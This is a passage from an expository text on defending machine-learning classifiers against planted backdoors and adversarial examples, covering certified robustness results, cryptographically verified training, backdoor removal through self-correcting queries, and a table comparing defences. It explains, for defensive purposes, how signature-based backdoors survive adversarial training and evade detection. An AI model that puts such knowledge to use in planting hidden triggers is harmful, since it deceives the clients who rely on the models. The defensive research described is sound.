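| ImageNet | 1.0 | Lipschitz network | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Smoothing | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | Smoothing | 68% | 29% |

Smoothing does much better on ImageNet, but Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the 64% has a standard error of about 5 points. Their certificates also have a small chance of being false and need 10,000 noisy copies of each picture. The Lipschitz certificates are exact and take very little computation, and their accuracy was still improving as Hu and colleagues made the networks larger.

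These figures are not comparable with the leaderboard results for adversarial training, which allow a change of 8/255 to every color value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 color values, so such a change can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, more than any CIFAR-10 radius in the table. A certificate of radius 0.14 covers a change of equal size to every value only if that size is below about 0.65/255, less than one brightness level. A network can therefore have high certified accuracy without a guarantee against the usual attacks.

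### Verifying how a network was trained

A client can also check how a network came about. Cryptographic proof systems let a supplier prove that a stated program, run on stated data, produced the weights, and checking the proof takes much less work than training. But the white-box backdoors of 2022 tamper only with the random numbers, so the client must be able to trust those as well. Goldwasser and colleagues list three options:

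- The client chooses the random numbers and gives them to the supplier.
- The supplier proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together. For example, each server commits to a random string before seeing the others, and the servers then combine the strings. The result is random if at least one server is honest.

Verified training can assure a client of things that no efficient inspection of the weights could establish. If the client knows that the random numbers used in a wide enough cosine network were generated honestly, the earlier counting argument shows that a key of moderate length almost certainly does not exist, so nobody has to search for one. A random compressing layer would still have colliding pairs if its random numbers were honest, but the supplier would not hold a key to them.

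With the proofs, the supplier's work takes considerably more computation than ordinary training. A more serious limitation is that the client has to specify the training procedure. The client can do this if it is only renting computing power, but not if it is hiring the supplier for expertise. Even when training is done correctly, poisoned data still installs the backdoor, and a network trained on clean data still has natural adversarial examples.

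### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues remove backdoors by using a suspect network only on inputs that a saboteur could not have singled out. The idea comes from programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, one can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results. Each of the three computations has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final answer is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without requiring anyone to find out where the program fails.

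Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues call a defence secure if it produces essentially the same "canonical" model or predictions from every sufficiently accurate network, so the output hardly depends on which network the supplier delivered. The client can check accuracy with ordinary test examples. The only security assumption is that the task has a suitable structure.

One suitable task has inputs that are random strings of +1s and −1s. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of selected coordinates. Suppose the correct labels closely follow a function in which every parity has a weight of either 0 or at least τ in absolute value. The defense then has two steps:

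1. Query the network to find all parities with large weights, using a method called the Goldreich–Levin algorithm.
2. Discard the network and estimate the weights of those parities from fresh labeled examples.

With τ = 0.3 and a mean squared error of at most 0.0025, the network's weights differ from the true ones by at most 0.1. Every parity that matters therefore has a weight of at least 0.2 in the network, and every other parity has at most 0.1. The saboteur cannot add a parity to the list or remove one, so the final model does not depend on what they did.

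This defense can take far less computation than training a new model. For functions that combine parities of at most log₂ n coordinates, it runs in polynomial time, while theorists conjecture that learning from random examples alone takes more than polynomial time. But the theorem applies only if the network is extremely accurate. With n = 100, the network can be wrong on only about 3 inputs in a million.

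Other suitable tasks have labels that are nearly a linear function of inputs spread evenly over a convex region. To predict the label of a suspicious input x\*, the defense draws a random line through x\* and picks two other points on it, chosen so that each point on its own is evenly distributed over the region. It queries the network at both points and extends the straight line through the two answers to x\*. It repeats this many times and takes the median result. This can work even if the saboteur has corrupted everything near x\*, because the network is accurate at most points in the region.

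In high dimensions, the two points are usually far from x\*, so small errors in the network's answers grow along the line. With 1,000 coordinates, the network's usual error must be 20,000 times smaller than the error the defence guarantees at x\*. Ignoring constants, an improved version reduces this growth from a factor of 1,000 to about 500 if the noise in the labels is harmless. For polynomials of degree k, the defence uses k + 1 points on each line, and the errors can grow by a factor on the order of (nk²)ᵏ.

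On these tasks, the defense also removes natural weaknesses, because it removes any error peculiar to one network, whether or not someone planted it. But photographs are not evenly distributed, and nobody knows a simple formula for their labels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a defense that only queries the network must assume something about the task. Without such an assumption, removing a backdoor is in general no easier than learning the task from scratch.

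### Which defense helps against which weakness

| Defense | Natural adversarial examples | Planted backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Reduces them, without a guarantee | Can miss triggers that attacks cannot find |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary data | Gives no protection | Usually leaves a signature check intact |
| Detection | Leaves them in place | Finds some, but not undetectable ones |
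| Lipschitz networks | Excludes them within the certified radius | Excludes them within the certified radius |
| Smoothing | Excludes them within the certified radius, with high confidence | Excludes them within the certified radius, with high confidence |
| Verified training | Leaves them in place | Excludes tampering with training, but not poisoned data |
| Removal without detection | Works on tasks with a known structure | Works on tasks with a known structure |

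The entries for Lipschitz networks and smoothing concern backdoors that let an attacker change an answer by slightly altering an input. Neither method protects against a secret whitelist.

As Brau and colleagues explain, adversarial training minimizes only a lower bound on the worst possible loss, because the attack it uses may miss the worst case. Minimizing that bound is still useful against natural weaknesses. But when a backdoor checks for a signature, the worst case is an input with a valid signature. A client could continue adversarial training until every attack failed, and the supplier's key might still work on every image.
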